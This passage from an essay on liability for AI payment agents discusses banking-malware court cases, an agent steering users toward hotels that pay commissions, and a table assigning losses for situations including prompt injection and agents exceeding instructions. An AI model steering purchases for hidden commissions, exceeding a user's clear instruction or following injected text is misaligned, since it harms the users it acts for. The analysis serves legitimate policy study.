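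Criminals then developed malware that waited until a customer had logged in and sent payments from inside the session. Regulation E does not protect businesses, so American courts had to decide who should bear their losses. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court held that a bank's security was not commercially reasonable after thieves took more than $500,000 from a construction company. The bank had asked security questions for almost every payment, which gave the malware more chances to record the answers, and it did not act when its system flagged the payments as risky. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court left a $440,000 loss with the customer, which had twice declined the bank's offer to require two employees to approve each transfer.

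The two decisions fit the economic model well. The bank was held responsible for security that only it could improve, and the customer was held responsible for refusing an easy and effective check. Customers who use AI agents should be held responsible for refusing such a check only if the company offers it just as clearly.

European rules later required banks to tie each online payment code to a specific amount and recipient. Some German banks do this with a small separate device that displays both, so malware on the customer's computer can't change them unnoticed. The equivalent for agents is an approval screen that the agent can't control, as in Google's payment protocol. Banks made these improvements in response to regulators and rising losses as well as liability. Once they had a strong enough reason, they were able to secure devices they didn't own.

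### Agents that merchants pay

Some losses involve no accident. Suppose an agent finds two suitable hotels, one for $900 and a slightly worse one for $1,000 that pays the agent's company a 10% commission. If the agent books the second, the user loses at least $100 and the company gains $100. The booking is within budget, the user may have approved it, and the hotel provides the room. None of the rules above would give the company a reason to change how the agent chooses unless the law treats the choice itself as a wrong.

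An agent company that earns money from merchants through fees, advertising or paid placement has a conflict of interest that the user can't see, so Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. Financial regulators dealt with a similar conflict by requiring brokers and advisers to disclose payments and act in the client's best interest. Wagman wants enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves, how its company discloses paid influence, and how an outsider can verify that the agent followed the user's wishes.

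Disclosure alone would probably achieve little, since users can ignore a line about commissions as easily as any other warning. The older law on human agents has a stronger remedy. An agent who secretly takes a commission normally has to hand it over to the person they represent, even if that person can't prove a loss. Under this rule, the company would owe the user $100 and would gain nothing by steering the booking.

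It is hard to decide what loyalty requires when more than one choice is reasonable. The $1,000 hotel may have better reviews or be closer to the station. A court could judge this more easily if the company had to record the options the agent considered and rank them without regard to commissions. A company could also avoid the conflict by passing commissions on to users, or by charging a subscription and refusing payments from merchants.

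### The five situations under each rule

The table shows who would bear the loss in the five situations from the start of this subject. It assumes the victim is the user, except where the user intends harm to a stranger. "Company" means the agent company. The thief or the author of the hidden text is always liable as well, but victims can rarely find them.

| Situation | User liability | Strict company liability | Strict liability with a user-fault defence | Shared fault | Fixed cap on the user's loss |
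|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user intends harm | User | Company | User, if the defence applies to strangers' claims | Mostly user; company too if it ignored foreseeable misuse | User, without the cap |
| The instruction is ambiguous | User | Company | Company, unless the user approved a clear screen | Split between them | User up to the cap, then company |
| The agent exceeds a clear instruction | User | Company | Company | Mostly company | User up to the cap, then company |
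| Prompt injection | User | Company | Company, unless the user ignored a specific alert | Mostly company; more for a user who widened permissions | User up to the cap, then company |
| A thief steals a login from the agent | User | Company | Company, unless the user was careless with it | Whoever protected it badly | User up to the cap, then bank or company |

Under each of the first two rules, the same party bears the loss whatever happened. This makes the rules easy to apply, but it also produces results that hardly anyone would defend. User liability makes a person pay for harm the agent caused by acting without asking, even if that person told it to ask first, and the strictest form of company liability makes the company pay for harassment that a user planned.

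The defence of user fault and the shared-fault rule match the outcome more closely to the facts of each case, so they require the interaction log and someone to interpret it. That effort may be worthwhile for a $10,000 loss. For a $30 shirt, a fixed cap with automatic refunds makes more sense, even if it sometimes compensates a careless user.

Harm to strangers needs a separate rule. If a user's fault gave the company a complete defence against everyone, a stranger whom the user harassed through an agent could claim only from that user, who might have no money. The law could instead limit the defence to the user's own claims. The company would then have to pay the stranger if its safeguards were inadequate, and could try to recover the money from the user.

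Compulsory insurance and safety rules have no column because neither determines who is liable. They can accompany any of the five liability rules, and are most useful when the liable party can't pay.

### Designers who cannot pay and users who cannot bargain

Suppose a start-up has $3 million and 50,000 users of the invented agent, none of whom check payments. It should expect 2,000 losses a year, totaling $20 million, without the spending cap, and 500, totaling $5 million, with it. Strict liability would bankrupt the start-up either way, so its owners gain nothing by spending $250,000 on the cap. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It leaves victims unpaid and removes the start-up's reason to be careful.

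Shavell lists several responses, including minimum assets for firms in risky businesses, safety regulation, and liability for another party that has some control over the firm. For agents, that party might be the model developer or a payment company that lets the agent connect to its network. Either could refuse to deal with a start-up that had no cap or insurance. This would protect users but also give large companies power over which small competitors could enter the market.

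Users may be able to pay for safety but have no way to ask for it. If bargaining were easy, the legal rule would matter less, because a user who had to bear the loss would offer the company $5 to add the cap, and the company would accept. In practice, the company offers standard terms, and the user must accept them or go without an agent.

Industry rules are unlikely to correct this by themselves. Wagman observes that AI laboratories, payment companies and commerce platforms are now writing the standards for agents, and that private standards work well for identity and payments because every participant benefits from compatible systems. They are weak on liability because every participant wants someone else to bear the loss. It is easiest to shift the loss to consumers, since few of them take part in the discussions.

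A legal right that users can't sign away would prevent this, as Regulation E's ban on waivers does, but it would raise the price. If strict liability adds $105 a year to every subscription, someone who lets an agent spend only $50 a month on groceries would help pay for the losses of people who connect their savings. Companies could reduce that unfairness by basing the price on the permissions a user grants, charging less for an agent limited to a separate $300 account than for one that can empty the main account.
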